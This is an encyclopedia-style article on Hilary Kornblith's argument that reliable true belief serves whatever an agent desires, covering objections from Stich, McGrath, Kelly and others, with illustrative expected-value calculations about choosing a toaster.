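# The argument that reliable true belief serves whatever desires an agent has

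## Why ask what true beliefs are good for?

The argument that reliable true belief serves whatever desires an agent has comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and of what it is to believe well or badly. The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith published it in 1993. He held that anyone who wants anything has reason to want a mind that reliably reaches the truth, because every choice depends on beliefs about its consequences. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who write about advanced artificial intelligence, later argued similarly that a capable AI system would seek knowledge and better reasoning under almost any goal. Both arguments rely on the premise that accurate beliefs make an agent more likely to get almost anything it might want.

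Kornblith wanted to know why it should matter when someone calls another person's beliefs unjustified. People make this criticism of one another and expect it to count for something.

### Epistemic norms and their authority

An epistemic norm is a standard for forming and revising beliefs, such as "believe what the evidence supports" or "don't believe something because you want it to be true". Côté-Bouchard, in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, describes these norms as claims about when belief, disbelief or suspended judgment is permitted, required or good. To call a belief unjustified is to say that it breaks such a norm.

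Asking what the norms require is different from asking why anyone should comply with them. Côté-Bouchard points to the same gap in ethics. A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but this doesn't explain why anyone should do what is right. Some norms may have little authority. Etiquette has rules that people can break, yet perhaps nobody has any reason to follow them beyond a wish to fit in.

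Some philosophers accept that epistemic norms are in the same position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, Allan Hazlett compares them to the rules of a club. Members might agree not to eat peas with a spoon, and on his view humans happen to have agreed to believe what the evidence supports. The comparison is strained in one respect, because a club can vote to abolish its rules, but a person who renounces all interest in justified belief can still be criticized when his beliefs depart from his evidence.

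Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, accepts that if someone tells him a belief of his is unjustified, he has a reason to give it up. The criticism is about how the belief arose or what supports it. Many other truths about a belief, such as that it is unfashionable or that his grandfather shared it, would give him no such reason. An account of epistemic norms has to explain why he should care about this criticism in particular, and Kornblith wants it to do so without making the norms mysterious. He mentions the theory that they bind us because God commands them, and calls it unpromising.

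### Epistemology as engineering

The question became pressing after 1969, when the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed to make epistemology part of psychology. Traditional epistemologists, with Descartes as their model, had relied on careful reflection and thought of their subject as independent of the sciences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* explains, naturalists want a close connection between the study of knowledge and empirical science. In his radical early version of naturalism, Quine thought that epistemologists should study how humans produce a rich theory of the world from meagre sensory stimulation, just as they would study any other natural process.

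Critics objected that such a study would describe beliefs without evaluating them. In *Epistemology as Engineering?*, Wrenn (2006) recounts Jaegwon Kim's argument that psychology can explain how we acquire our beliefs but not what justifies them. Since knowledge requires justification, Kim concludes, a theory that leaves out justification also leaves out knowledge.

Quine answered in 1986 that he had never meant to abandon norms. Normative epistemology, he wrote, is a branch of engineering, the "technology of truth-seeking". It borrows from any science that helps. Mathematics exposes the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, and psychology exposes wishful thinking. The scientific finding that information about the world reaches us only through our senses gives us reason to distrust soothsayers. Wrenn compares this to civil engineering, which uses physics,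 geology and economics to tell good bridge designs from bad ones. A design that is good for pedestrians can be bad for cars, so whether it is good depends on the bridge's purpose. Once someone has fixed that purpose, which design works is a factual question.

Philosophers call a recommendation of this sort a hypothetical imperative, which binds an agent only if the agent has a certain goal, while a categorical imperative binds regardless. The terms are Immanuel Kant's, and he used them more strictly than most epistemologists do. Kornblith, for example, bases hypothetical imperatives on an agent's desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant's hypothetical imperatives apply to someone who has committed to an end, and merely desiring it isn't enough.

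A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do or believe something because it helps achieve a goal one has. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, money under the mattress is good only for what it buys, while health is useful in many ways but most people would want it even if it weren't.

In this vocabulary, Quine's engineering yields hypothetical imperatives for people who want truth, but no reason to make truth the target. Kornblith asks whether Quine was only observing that many people happen to have this goal, or whether some deeper fact about true belief recommends it to us. This omission matters because sound instructions can serve a worthless end. Wrenn's example is advice on how to get the most out of heroin, which may be correct. By the time Kornblith wrote, some naturalists had proposed replacing truth with biological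 fitness as the target, and others wanted to balance truth against further aims. Nobody can settle this kind of dispute by measuring how efficiently a method reaches truth, since the parties disagree about whether to measure that.

### The appeal to the meaning of "justified"

Alvin Goldman, also a naturalist, had an answer that did not depend on anyone's goals. In his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*, he analysed the ordinary concept of justification by testing proposed definitions against intuitions about cases. Kornblith draws an argument from that analysis. Calling a belief justified means, in part, that it is in some respect a good one to have. It also means, roughly, that the belief came from a truth-conducive process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. So the meaning of the word guarantees that being truth-conducive is good, and anyone who asks what is good about it has failed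 to understand the word.

Stephen Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, asks the reader to imagine a distant people who reason very differently from us and apply different standards when they praise beliefs. Each group's reasoning meets its own standards, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which way to reason. We would first need a reason to prefer one set of standards to the other, and the meanings of our words can't provide one. Stich concludes that only a person who valued inherited standards for their own sake, whatever they happened to be, should care whether his thinking satisfied them.

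Stich anticipated a reply in the spirit of Wittgenstein, that justifications have to stop somewhere and that they stop with the standards built into our language. He agreed that they stop somewhere. But people have many other values that bear on their thinking, such as happiness, the power to predict and control nature, or truth itself, and they can ask whether their standards of justification serve any of these.

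Goldman suggested in 1991 that if other cultures had other standards, we might add them to our own. Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, answered that learning to apply a standard is different from caring about the result. If a culture prized beliefs for agreeing with a venerated text, he could become expert at grading beliefs in this way and still attach no value to the grades. He added that his argument had never required such cultures to exist, only that countless other standards are possible and that nothing distinguishes ours except that we use it.

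Kornblith sided with Stich here, and he found support in Goldman's own book. On Goldman's analysis, the ordinary concept of justification judges a process by how reliable it would be in "normal worlds", which are worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Goldman allowed that a different concept, perhaps one tied to reliability in the actual world, might be preferable. Kornblith observes that the standard for what is "preferable" must then come from outside the ordinary concept, because judging by our present standards can only favor those same standards. He adds that it makes no difference whether philosophers discover the meaning of "justified" by reflection or, as Goldman later proposed, by psychological experiment. Goldman may well be right about what the word means, but that wouldn't explain why anyone should want justified beliefs.

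### Stich's pragmatic proposal

Stich's own answer, in his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, was to judge ways of thinking by what they deliver. The best system of cognitive processes for a person is the one most likely to bring about the things that this person intrinsically values, which is to say her final goals. His examples are health, happiness and the well-being of one's children. The method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For each system S that the person might use, estimate the probability of each possible outcome o, multiply it by a number for how much she values that outcome, and add up the results:

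expected value of S = Σ P(o | S) × V(o)

The system with the highest total ranks first. This removes the puzzle about authority, since the score measures only what the person already cares about.

If we judge ways of thinking by how well they serve what a person values, we have to accept relativism. People value different things, so the same way of thinking can be right for one person and wrong for another. Overrating one's own talents, for example, might be good for someone who most wants to be cheerful but bad for a surgeon who most wants her patients to live.

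Stich deliberately gave truth no special place in the formula. He makes the point with a thought experiment in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (Stich 1991), a summary of two chapters of his book. A powerful Genie offers to change how our minds work, and one of the changes would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich contends that most of us would not find this offer especially tempting if we saw clearly what it involved.

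Stich's reason is that true belief is as much an accident of culture as justified belief. If beliefs are states of the brain, a belief can be true only if something pairs that brain state with a possible state of affairs. The pairing we use depends on complicated causal links between our concepts and things in the world, but there are others. For example, the belief that Thales drank water is true on the usual pairing if a certain ancient sage drank H2O. On another pairing, it is "TRUE*" if he drank either H2O or XYZ, an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different chemistry. Stich sees nothing in the usual pairing that makes it worth wanting for its own sake, and he thinks some rival would probably serve our other goals better.

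Gilbert Harman and Goldman both suspected that this argument proves too much. If it shows that we shouldn't care whether our beliefs are true, a parallel argument should show that we needn't care whether our desires are satisfied, and Stich's proposal depends on our caring about that. Stich admitted that the objection had long worried him, but replied that the Genie's parallel offer would be to change our desires so that the world as it is satisfies more of them, which hardly anyone finds attractive. This reply seems to miss the harder part of the objection. A desire must also be paired with some state of affairs before anything can satisfy it, and if the choice of pairing is arbitrary for beliefs, it is hard to see why it would be less arbitrary for desires.

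### Resting the norms on a goal

Kornblith took from Stich the idea that desire is a promising source of authority for epistemic norms. Someone who desires something already has a reason to care about it, so nothing further needs explaining. This view is now called epistemic instrumentalism, and it holds that epistemic norms have authority over us because following them helps us achieve our goals. Kornblith wanted a version without the relativism, and he distinguished three forms it could take. The norms might depend on a goal that some people have, on a goal that everyone has, or on having any goal at all.

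The most modest form relies on a goal that some people have. An author can stipulate a goal, such as truth, and evaluate beliefs by how well they serve it. Readers who share the goal will take an interest, and others needn't. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm 2008) discusses Ernest Sosa's related view that epistemology is one field of criticism among many. Experts can tell good coffee from bad, and good marksmanship from poor, whether or not they see any value in coffee or shooting.

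Kornblith finds this view coherent and thinks it would explain a good deal, because many people do care about truth. But he objects that it makes real disagreements about the aim of inquiry unintelligible. Some philosophers say that inquiry aims at truth alone, others would add comprehensiveness and speed, and others would replace truth with biological fitness. If each had merely stipulated an end, they would have nothing to argue about.

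He therefore offers an improved version, in which the parties start from an activity they all value, usually science, and ask which goals make sense of it. People can be wrong about whether a desire for truth explains what scientists do. But the resulting norms bind only those who value science, which Kornblith considers a serious loss. Anyone who thinks that people indifferent to science are making a mistake will want more than this.

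A goal that everyone shares would make up for the loss, but Kornblith doubts that there is one. Human beings are very diverse, he writes, and "some of us are quite strange". Certainly not everyone values science. When a referee suggested that control over nature might be a better candidate, he replied that some people sincerely regard the wish to control nature as perverse.

Curiosity may look like a stronger candidate. Aristotle said that all humans by nature desire to know, and Grimm finds the same thought in later work by Goldman and William Alston, who hold that curiosity makes true belief worth having for its own sake. But hardly anyone wants to know the 323rd entry in the Wichita, Kansas, telephone directory, to use Goldman's example, so he and Alston limited the value of truth to topics that interest us. Grimm replies with the case of a person who idly and carelessly counts the specks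 of dust on a desk and concludes that there are eighteen. The belief is unjustified even if it is correct, so the norm applies even though no one was curious about the answer.

Kant believed that happiness is the one end, apart from the ends of morality, that every human being has by nature. He also thought it too vague to yield strict imperatives, since people decide for themselves what their happiness consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the rules for reaching it mere "counsels". Even if Kant was right that everyone wants to be happy, Stich would have asked for a further argument that true beliefs make people happier, since a norm in favour of truth would not follow without one.

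The remaining form of instrumentalism makes epistemic norms conditional on wanting something, whatever it is. Everyone who values anything meets that condition, so people don't need to share a goal.

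## Kornblith's argument from everyday choice

Kornblith reaches a norm of this kind by asking what is wrong with Stich's proposal to rank ways of thinking by how well they deliver whatever a person values for its own sake. His first complaint is that the proposal replaces epistemic evaluation with something else. We usually treat the epistemic verdict on a belief as one of several, alongside moral and aesthetic verdicts, and these can conflict. Kornblith thinks an epistemic impropriety would be worth committing if it assured world peace. Stich would have to call that thought self-contradictory, because his verdict on a belief already takes in everything the person values, including world peace. Stich's examples of valued things, such as health, also have little to do with knowledge.

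This complaint would probably not trouble Stich. In *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, McGrath suspects that Stich would happily agree that his standard isn't epistemic, and add that it does better than any epistemic standard. Kornblith therefore also has to show that Stich's standard fails as a guide to getting what one wants. His attempt to do so gives him the argument for his own view.

### The steps of the argument

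The argument begins with what people do whenever they choose between options.

1. Every agent wants something.
2. To get what it wants, an agent compares the likely consequences of its options and picks the option whose consequences it values most.
3. This comparison serves the agent's wants only if the agent is accurate about the consequences of each option, about what it values, and about the arithmetic that combines them.
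4. So every agent has reason to want a mind that reliably reaches the truth, whether or not it cares about truth for its own sake.
5. The agent uses the same mind for every comparison, whichever want is at stake. So it has reason to judge that mind by how well it reaches the truth, and to keep most of its other values out of the judgment.

The first step mentions no particular desire, which is why the conclusion can apply to everyone.

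The third step contains the usefulness premise, which is that accurate beliefs improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, almost whatever that is. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, observes that anyone who values truth as a means to other goals implicitly assumes something like this. The words "only if" are too strong if taken literally, because a shopper with false beliefs may still pick the right product by luck. The premise therefore has to be about how likely she is to succeed. She also doesn't need certainty. Kornblith remarks in a note that accurate probabilities would work as well as true beliefs, and that this doesn't help Stich.

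The third step is about the beliefs an agent uses in a particular comparison, but the fourth is about the agent's mind as a whole. McGrath suggests how to fill this gap. The few beliefs that settle a choice depend on a vast set of others. Someone who expects a toaster to last ten years may be relying on beliefs about its maker, a reviewer's honesty and how often she makes toast. If she wants the final belief to be true, she should want the earlier ones to be true as well. McGrath sees a similarity here to W. K. Clifford, the Victorian mathematician who held all belief to a high standard of evidence.

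Kornblith disagrees with Stich at the fifth step. A dieter needs an accurate bathroom scale because he wants to lose weight. A scale that reads low might please him but would be no use to him, so he has to judge the scale without regard to his wish to weigh less. Kornblith thinks we are in the same position with our own minds. We need them to evaluate options relative to our many concerns, so the standards by which we judge our minds "must remain insulated from most of what we intrinsically value".

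### Choosing a toaster

Kornblith's example is a choice between two toasters. The buyer works out what would follow from buying each one, assigns a value to each consequence and does simple arithmetic. She relies on her own mind at every stage. If she gets the consequences, her values or the sums wrong, she has no reason to care which toaster scores higher.

Kornblith gives no figures, but some invented ones make the argument easier to check. Suppose that one toaster is worth 10 to the buyer and the other 4, measured by whatever she happens to want. If her mind ranks the two correctly with probability q, she can expect

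10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q

This is 9.4 with q = 0.9 and 7 with q = 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss. The extra accuracy is therefore worth 2.4 to her in this one purchase, even if she doesn't care about truth for its own sake.

Now suppose that she cares only about happiness and has adopted a mind that produces whatever beliefs are pleasant. On Kornblith's account, when she shops for a toaster, she won't learn what would follow from buying each one, because she will believe whatever it would make her happiest to believe about them. She will be just as unreliable about what she values and about which purchase would serve her interests overall. Say that her pleasant beliefs are worth 1 in comfort, and that she picks the better toaster only half the time. She can then expect 7 from the toaster plus 1 from her beliefs, for a total of 8, which is less happiness than she would have had with a mind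 that aimed at truth.

If comfort were worth more than 2.4, the buyer would do better with the pleasant mind in this purchase. A buyer who chooses with accuracy q instead of tossing a coin gains (q − 0.5) times the difference in value between the options, which is small when little is at stake. But the same person uses the same mind to decide about medicines, savings and when to cross the road, where the options can differ in value by far more than two toasters do. Kornblith's argument is therefore more convincing about all the choices in a person's life than about any single choice.

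Kornblith argues that Stich's proposal defeats itself. If we let everything we value except truth decide how we think, we lose the ability to make choices that serve those same values. He adds that the trouble would arise even for someone who didn't care how her beliefs affected her actions. Suppose that after a year the buyer wonders whether to keep her pleasant mind. She has to use that same mind to compare it with the alternatives. She will believe whatever is nicest to believe about that question too, so even if she was right to adopt this mind, she can no longer check.

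Goldman argued along similar lines in his 1991 comment on Stich's book. Kornblith reports that he had already written his own paper when Goldman sent him a draft, which overlapped a good deal with his criticism of Stich. Stich's published reply to Goldman does not address the charge of self-defeat, but it includes a remark that seems to help Kornblith. Stich writes that when deciding how to reason, what he really wants to know is which decision is most likely to lead to things he finds intrinsically valuable. To know that, he would need true beliefs about the consequences of his decisions, and Kornblith thinks everybody needs such beliefs.

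### Does the buyer need truth, or something close to it?

A referee reminded Kornblith that Stich would reject the toaster example's assumption that a cost-benefit calculation needs truths in particular, because Stich had argued that a rival pairing such as TRUE* would serve us better. Kornblith answered only that defenders of such calculations have traditionally made this assumption, and that he would be interested to see Stich rebuild the calculations on another basis.

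*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable (2010)* finds that Stich's argument gives little support to his conclusion, but reaches a similar conclusion from the same starting point. It argues that some of the truthlike properties "screen off" truth. One property screens off another when, once we know that a thing has the first, learning that it has the second tells us nothing more about the result. If a truthlike property screened off truth, it would explain why a belief is useful, and the belief's truth would add nothing to the explanation.

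A buyer who wrongly values the two toasters at 9 and 5 buys the same one as a buyer who correctly values them at 10 and 4, because both rank them correctly and only the ranking matters here. This does seem to limit how accurate a mind has to be, since an error does no harm in a choice it is too small to change. It is less clear that truth makes no difference. Both buyers believe that the first toaster is better, and that belief is true in the ordinary sense. If it had been false, they would have bought the worse toaster.

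### The mixed mind

The main objection to Kornblith is to his assumption that the minds Stich would recommend, those good at producing happiness and other valued things, will hold mostly untrue beliefs. Kornblith considers this fair to Stich, whose proposal would lose its interest if it favoured the same minds as a standard based on truth. McGrath calls this the "divergence assumption" and thinks that a supporter of Stich should not grant it. The assumption also fits badly with Kornblith's own conclusion that true beliefs help people get what they want, because a mind that is very good at getting people what they want should then hold many true beliefs.

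The toaster figures support this. Stich's formula adds up all the consequences of having a certain mind, including the purchases its owner makes. It therefore gives the pleasant mind 8 and the accurate mind 9.4, so anyone who followed Stich would choose the accurate one. Kornblith has shown that a mind full of pleasant falsehoods is a poor choice, but Stich never had to recommend it.

McGrath describes a mind that Stich could recommend, whose beliefs are true except where false ones would serve the person better. False beliefs about toasters, the speed of an oncoming car or the edge of a cliff are unlikely to help anyone, but false beliefs about oneself, politics or religion may. A man might benefit from believing, against the evidence, that he is the most popular person in his neighbourhood, or from sharing the opinions of his community's leaders whether or not they are true. McGrath notes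 that Selim Berker has made similar criticisms.

Suppose the flattering belief about popularity provides as much comfort as the pleasant mind's beliefs, a value of 1, and doesn't impair its owner's judgment of toasters. This mixed mind then does better than both of the others.

| Mind | Chance of ranking the toasters correctly | Expected value of the purchase | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
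| Accurate throughout | 0.9 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Believes whatever is pleasant | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Accurate about toasters, flattering about popularity | 0.9 | 9.4 | 1 | 10.4 |

McGrath thinks Kornblith has shown that anyone with desires has a good reason to want true beliefs, but not that this reason is stronger than the reason to want a mixed mind. McGrath compares this to the case of Glaucon, who asks in Plato's *Republic* why he should be moral. Someone might convince Glaucon that moral people enjoy a special satisfaction and avoid the tiring work of keeping up a deception. Glaucon would then have to admit that he has some reason to be moral, but he could still maintain that he has more reason not to be.

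### Whether anyone could have such a mind

McGrath also suggests a reply on Kornblith's behalf, borrowed from the debate about rule utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians ask which rules would do the most good, and they call an act right if the best rules recommend or require it. A critic can propose the rule "always perform whichever act will do the most good", and no other rule seems able to do more good. Rule utilitarians usually answer that nobody can use this rule. People have to choose among rules they can follow, and none of those picks out the best act every time.

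Kornblith could say something similar about the rule "believe the truth, except where a falsehood would serve you better". If people cannot follow this rule, the mixed mind's score of 10.4 is irrelevant, because nobody has that option. Forming beliefs by reliable methods might then be better than any alternative people could adopt.

One reason to think that the mixed mind would be hard to maintain is McGrath's own point that our beliefs feed into one another. Suppose that the man with the flattering belief considers standing for the residents' committee, or lending money to a neighbour on the strength of their friendship. How his choice turns out now depends partly on his popularity, which he is wrong about. To avoid the mistake, he would have to drop the flattering belief whenever it started to matter, and something in his mind would have to keep track of how popular he really was. He would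 also find it hard to review the arrangement, because he can't work out whether the belief is still worth having without asking whether it is true, and an honest answer might destroy it.

A mixed mind may still be possible, and it need not work perfectly to be worth having. Suppose the flattery spreads a little and makes its owner a worse judge of toasters. If his accuracy is now q, he can expect 4 + 6q + 1, which is more than the accurate mind's 9.4 as long as q has not fallen from 0.9 to below roughly 0.73. If the flattering belief were worth only 0.2 instead of 1, q would have to stay above about 0.87. Whether the mixed mind is better than the accurate one therefore depends on how much comfort a false belief brings, how far its effects spread and how much harm the resulting mistakes do.

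These are facts about human psychology that philosophical reflection on the nature of choice won't reveal. McGrath says we need empirical evidence about which ways of forming beliefs are available to people as they are, and which could become available through social influence and other means. Experiments on people who hold flattering beliefs are directly relevant to this question.

Simion, in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, extends the point to the usefulness premise. Kornblith is a naturalist, yet he defends the premise from the armchair. Simion asks us to imagine a world in which people do best when they get things slightly wrong. They think themselves a little cleverer and better looking than they are, are too optimistic about the future, and use rough estimates of distances and probabilities. Some researchers have argued that this is the actual world. Simion doesn't believe it, and she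 suspects that the cases stand out because they are exceptional. But she points out that the question still needs to be investigated, even though she agrees with Kornblith.

### How much Kornblith claims

Kornblith's universal norm is a hypothetical imperative whose condition everyone happens to meet. He doesn't hold that truth is valuable for its own sake. He expects some philosophers to want a categorical norm, and he wouldn't be hostile to an account of one, but he sees no way of giving it substance. His own norm would not bind an agent that wanted nothing and, as McGrath adds, it applies to beings of a kind that use beliefs to weigh up costs and benefits.

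Kornblith calls truth "pre-eminent" but thinks choosing well makes other demands too. A perfectly accurate mind that couldn't finish its calculations in time to act on them would be of little value. McGrath is sure that Kornblith would also count relevance among these demands, since a mind that held only truths of pure mathematics would be no help in deciding what to buy. This lets Kornblith make sense of disputes about the aim of inquiry, which were unintelligible when the goal was merely stipulated. Philosophers who disagree about whether speed matters alongside truth can now argue about what the task of choosing requires.

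Kornblith assumes that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it, which many ethicists have come to question since he wrote. McGrath mentions Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he comes across. The urge alone doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn one on. T. M. Scanlon has argued that reasons come from the things we desire, such as pleasure or achievement, rather than from our desiring them. McGrath thinks Kornblith could start instead from the aims people have reason to have. True beliefs would also make people more likely to achieve those aims.

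Simion raises a related worry about bad desires. A heavy smoker's true beliefs about where to buy cigarettes help him do something that harms him, and she doubts that a norm based on such a desire has much force. This is a serious problem for an account of why epistemic norms have authority, but it doesn't undermine the usefulness premise, because the smoker's true beliefs still help him get what he wants.

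She also argues that once we have the result, the true belief that led to it adds no further value. In an example she takes from Linda Zagzebski, a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, once the buyer has the right toaster, it makes no difference that a true belief led her to it. Kornblith can probably accept this, because the buyer has to choose before she knows which toaster is right, and at that point she has every reason to prefer a reliable mind.

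Kornblith kept the argument nine years later in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002). There he set out to study knowledge itself rather than our concept of it, and he treated knowledge as a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. This descriptive theory faces the same objection as Quine's early naturalism, that it leaves norms out. Kornblith answers it in the fifth chapter, *Normativity and Natural Knowledge*, whose section headings follow the order of the 1993 paper: the meaning of epistemic terms, particular desires, the totality of things we value, and universal hypothetical imperatives. As before, the norms depend on our having some desires, whatever they are. Kornblith had used the argument in 1993 to explain why we should care whether our beliefs are justified, and in the book he also uses it to defend his theory against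 the objection about norms.

In 2021 Kornblith wrote that nature sets the standard for knowledge, since animals with less reliable minds tend to die out. McGrath replies that people can still ask why they should care about meeting a standard that nature set, so the argument from choice is still needed.

McGrath is less convinced that the argument can do everything Kornblith wanted. Kornblith began with a single belief, which he has reason to give up if someone shows him that it is unjustified. McGrath argues that the general usefulness of having a reliable mind doesn't explain why he has that reason.

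## Thought experiments in which truth does not serve the goal

McGrath's complaint is about single beliefs, which philosophers usually argue about by inventing cases. They stipulate a person's desires and evidence, and readers judge whether that person has a reason to believe what the evidence supports. These judgments are a kind of evidence, since a theory of reasons ought to agree with at least the clearest of them. Three cases bear most directly on Kornblith's argument.

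### The traveller, the filmgoer and the idle fact

In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich describes a traveller who has a true belief about when his flight leaves. He arrives on time, boards the plane and dies when it crashes. If he had wrongly thought the flight left later, he would have missed it and lived. The case is a counterexample to the claim that a true belief always serves a person better than a false one.

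Kornblith doesn't need that claim, because the usefulness premise is about chances. Suppose that missing a flight is worth 0 to a traveller, catching it safely is worth 1, and dying in a crash is worth minus one million. If one flight in ten million kills its passengers, a true belief about the departure time is worth about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to him on each trip. He has to decide when to leave home before he knows whether his flight will crash. If it does crash, a second true belief, that this plane would crash, would also have saved him. He was harmed because he knew one relevant truth without the other. Nobody knows everything relevant to a choice, so this could happen to anyone, and Kornblith's premise depends on how often it does.

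The filmgoer example comes from Thomas Kelly's 2003 article *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*. By epistemic rationality Kelly means, roughly, believing what your evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. He argues against the view that people who do this are simply taking the means to their goal of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. According to the seminar notes *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), one of his examples is a film he hasn't seen. He wants to avoid believing the truth about how it ends. If someone reliable tells him the ending anyway, he seems to have an excellent reason to believe it, although believing it defeats his goal.

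Later writers often use Côté-Bouchard's version, and Willoughby (2023) examines it at length in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*. In this version, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it after work. That morning, a colleague who thinks he has already seen it shouts to him that a certain character dies.

Kelly's other kind of case involves a fact that is irrelevant to everything the agent wants. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, quote his example of whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. Kelly says he has no goal, "cognitive or otherwise", that a true belief about this would serve or a false one would hinder. Yet if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have strong reasons to believe it, just as strong as if he had looked for the evidence because he wanted to know.

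Each of Kelly's cases blocks a reply to the other. One reply to the film case is that the filmgoer does want the truth about the film but wants the surprise more. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* points out that this reply doesn't work for Russell's handedness, where no competing goal outweighs the wish for truth. One reply to the handedness case is that a trivial fact could always turn out to be useful, but the filmgoer's belief would definitely spoil the surprise.

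### The objection from too few reasons

Mark Schroeder named the resulting objection in 2007, saying that instrumentalism appears to give people too few reasons. The argument has four steps when applied to Max.

1. If epistemic norms get their authority from our goals, Max has an epistemic reason to believe his colleague only if believing him would serve one of Max's goals.
2. Believing him would serve none of Max's goals.
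3. Max has an epistemic reason to believe him all the same.
4. So epistemic norms don't get all their authority from our goals.

Kelly aimed the argument at people who appeal to a goal of having true beliefs. Kornblith doesn't appeal to that goal, but the words "or otherwise" are broad enough to include him. If evidence gives Max a reason to believe something even though believing it serves none of his desires, the authority of evidence can't come from his desires.

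One reply is that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so anyone who forms a belief takes on this aim. Kelly answers that hearts have the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has the goal of pumping blood. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* adds that the reply wouldn't cover a person who has evidence but hasn't yet formed a belief, even though he too seems to have a reason to believe.

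### Leite, Kelly and the appeal to policy

In a 2007 reply to Kelly, Adam Leite questioned the first step. He suggested that a person's goals might be best served by accepting a system of norms under which belief on good evidence is praiseworthy, even when a particular belief doesn't help them. Max's reason to believe his colleague would then come from the usefulness of the whole system. Leite isn't an instrumentalist, but Willoughby finds a similar idea in Kornblith, who defends a general way of forming beliefs without claiming that each belief is useful.

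Côté-Bouchard's distinction between norm-instrumentalism and source-instrumentalism shows why this position is coherent. Norm-instrumentalism is about the norms themselves, and source-instrumentalism is about where their normativity comes from. The two are independent, because a norm can require Max to believe what the evidence supports, without mentioning his goals, while his goals explain why he should have that norm.

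Leite and Kelly also disagreed about evidence. Kelly, who defended his article the same year in *Evidence and Normativity* (2007), thought that having evidence for a claim was enough to give a person a reason to believe it, whereas Leite thought that a person could have the evidence without the reason. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) sides with Leite. Buckley in effect does too in *Against Evidential Minimalism*, arguing that a person can have strong evidence for something, meet all the other minimal conditions for having a reason to believe it, fail to believe it and still deserve no criticism.

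If they are right, the third step is less secure than it looks. Readers may mistake the strength of Max's evidence for a reason to believe. But this point is of limited help. Suppose Max responds to the news by becoming convinced that the character survives. Most people would call that irrational, and it isn't enough to say that he was free to ignore the evidence.

Willoughby doubts that the appeal to policy gains anything. If following the policy on this occasion is useful to Max, perhaps because it keeps up a good habit, he has an ordinary instrumental reason and the policy isn't needed to supply one. If following it isn't useful to him, any reason he has to follow it is not instrumental. Critics of rule utilitarianism use a similar dilemma.

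To test the point about habits, Willoughby supposes that Max knows he is about to die. His working day ends in a minute, he lives next door, and all he wants is to watch the last episode unspoiled. The habit of respecting evidence will have almost no further chance to help him. Yet it seems just as irrational for him to reject what his colleague says.

### The seatbelt

McGrath has a more precise objection to the appeal to policy. He grants that a reason for a general policy can give some reason to follow it in a particular case. He has a reason to want to wear a seatbelt whenever he is in a moving car, and this gives him some reason, though a very weak one, to wear one when he moves his car from the driveway to the quiet street outside. If the belt were uncomfortable that day, the discomfort alone might outweigh that reason.

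McGrath thinks that a case like this, in which no other reasons are present, shows how strong a reason inherited from a policy's usefulness is. Such a reason is always weak when the policy covers something we do repeatedly, such as forming beliefs. But evidence that rules out a claim gives us a very strong and probably conclusive reason not to believe it, so that reason can't be inherited from the usefulness of a policy.

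A person's habit of respecting evidence hardly ever depends on one belief. Max will go on believing his colleagues tomorrow whatever he does about the television series. His situation differs from that of a man who knows he will never wear a seatbelt again if he leaves it off today, and who therefore has a strong reason to put it on.

McGrath's second objection is about what kind of reason evidence provides. A man driving on the motorway from Philadelphia to New York has reason to wear a seatbelt because that particular drive is dangerous. If someone asked why he bothered to wear one in his driveway, he would cite his policy of wearing one. Now suppose he thinks his cat is outdoors, and his wife remarks how cute it looks asleep on the bookshelf. If someone asked why he had changed his mind, he would say that his wife had just told him where the cat was. It would be odd for him to cite the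 benefits of having true beliefs. His reason for changing his mind is like his reason for wearing a seatbelt on the motorway because both come from the situation he is in.

A defender of Kornblith might answer that a policy of respecting evidence works only if the person following it treats evidence as decisive. A football referee may have no strong reason to be refereeing, but once he is, a clear foul in the penalty area settles what he must do. Similarly, respecting evidence may be useful only to people who don't reconsider its usefulness each time. This would explain why evidence feels decisive to us. It wouldn't show that Max has a strong reason to follow the policy today, since a referee could also have good reason to walk off the pitch.

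Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Mattias Skipper instead tie each reason to a particular question. They hold that a reason to have a true belief about whether something is so gives a person a reason to believe that it is so, and that this second reason gets stronger as the evidence does. This fits the way evidence works better than a general policy does. McGrath objects that the strength of the resulting reason depends too heavily on what the person wants. Suppose, for illustration, that we multiply the importance of the question by the probability that the belief is true. Someone who rates a question at 9 and has evidence that makes the answer 60 per cent probable gets 5.4, as does someone who rates it at 6 and has evidence that makes the answer 90 per cent probable. Yet the second person seems to have a much better reason to believe the answer.

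### Two questions

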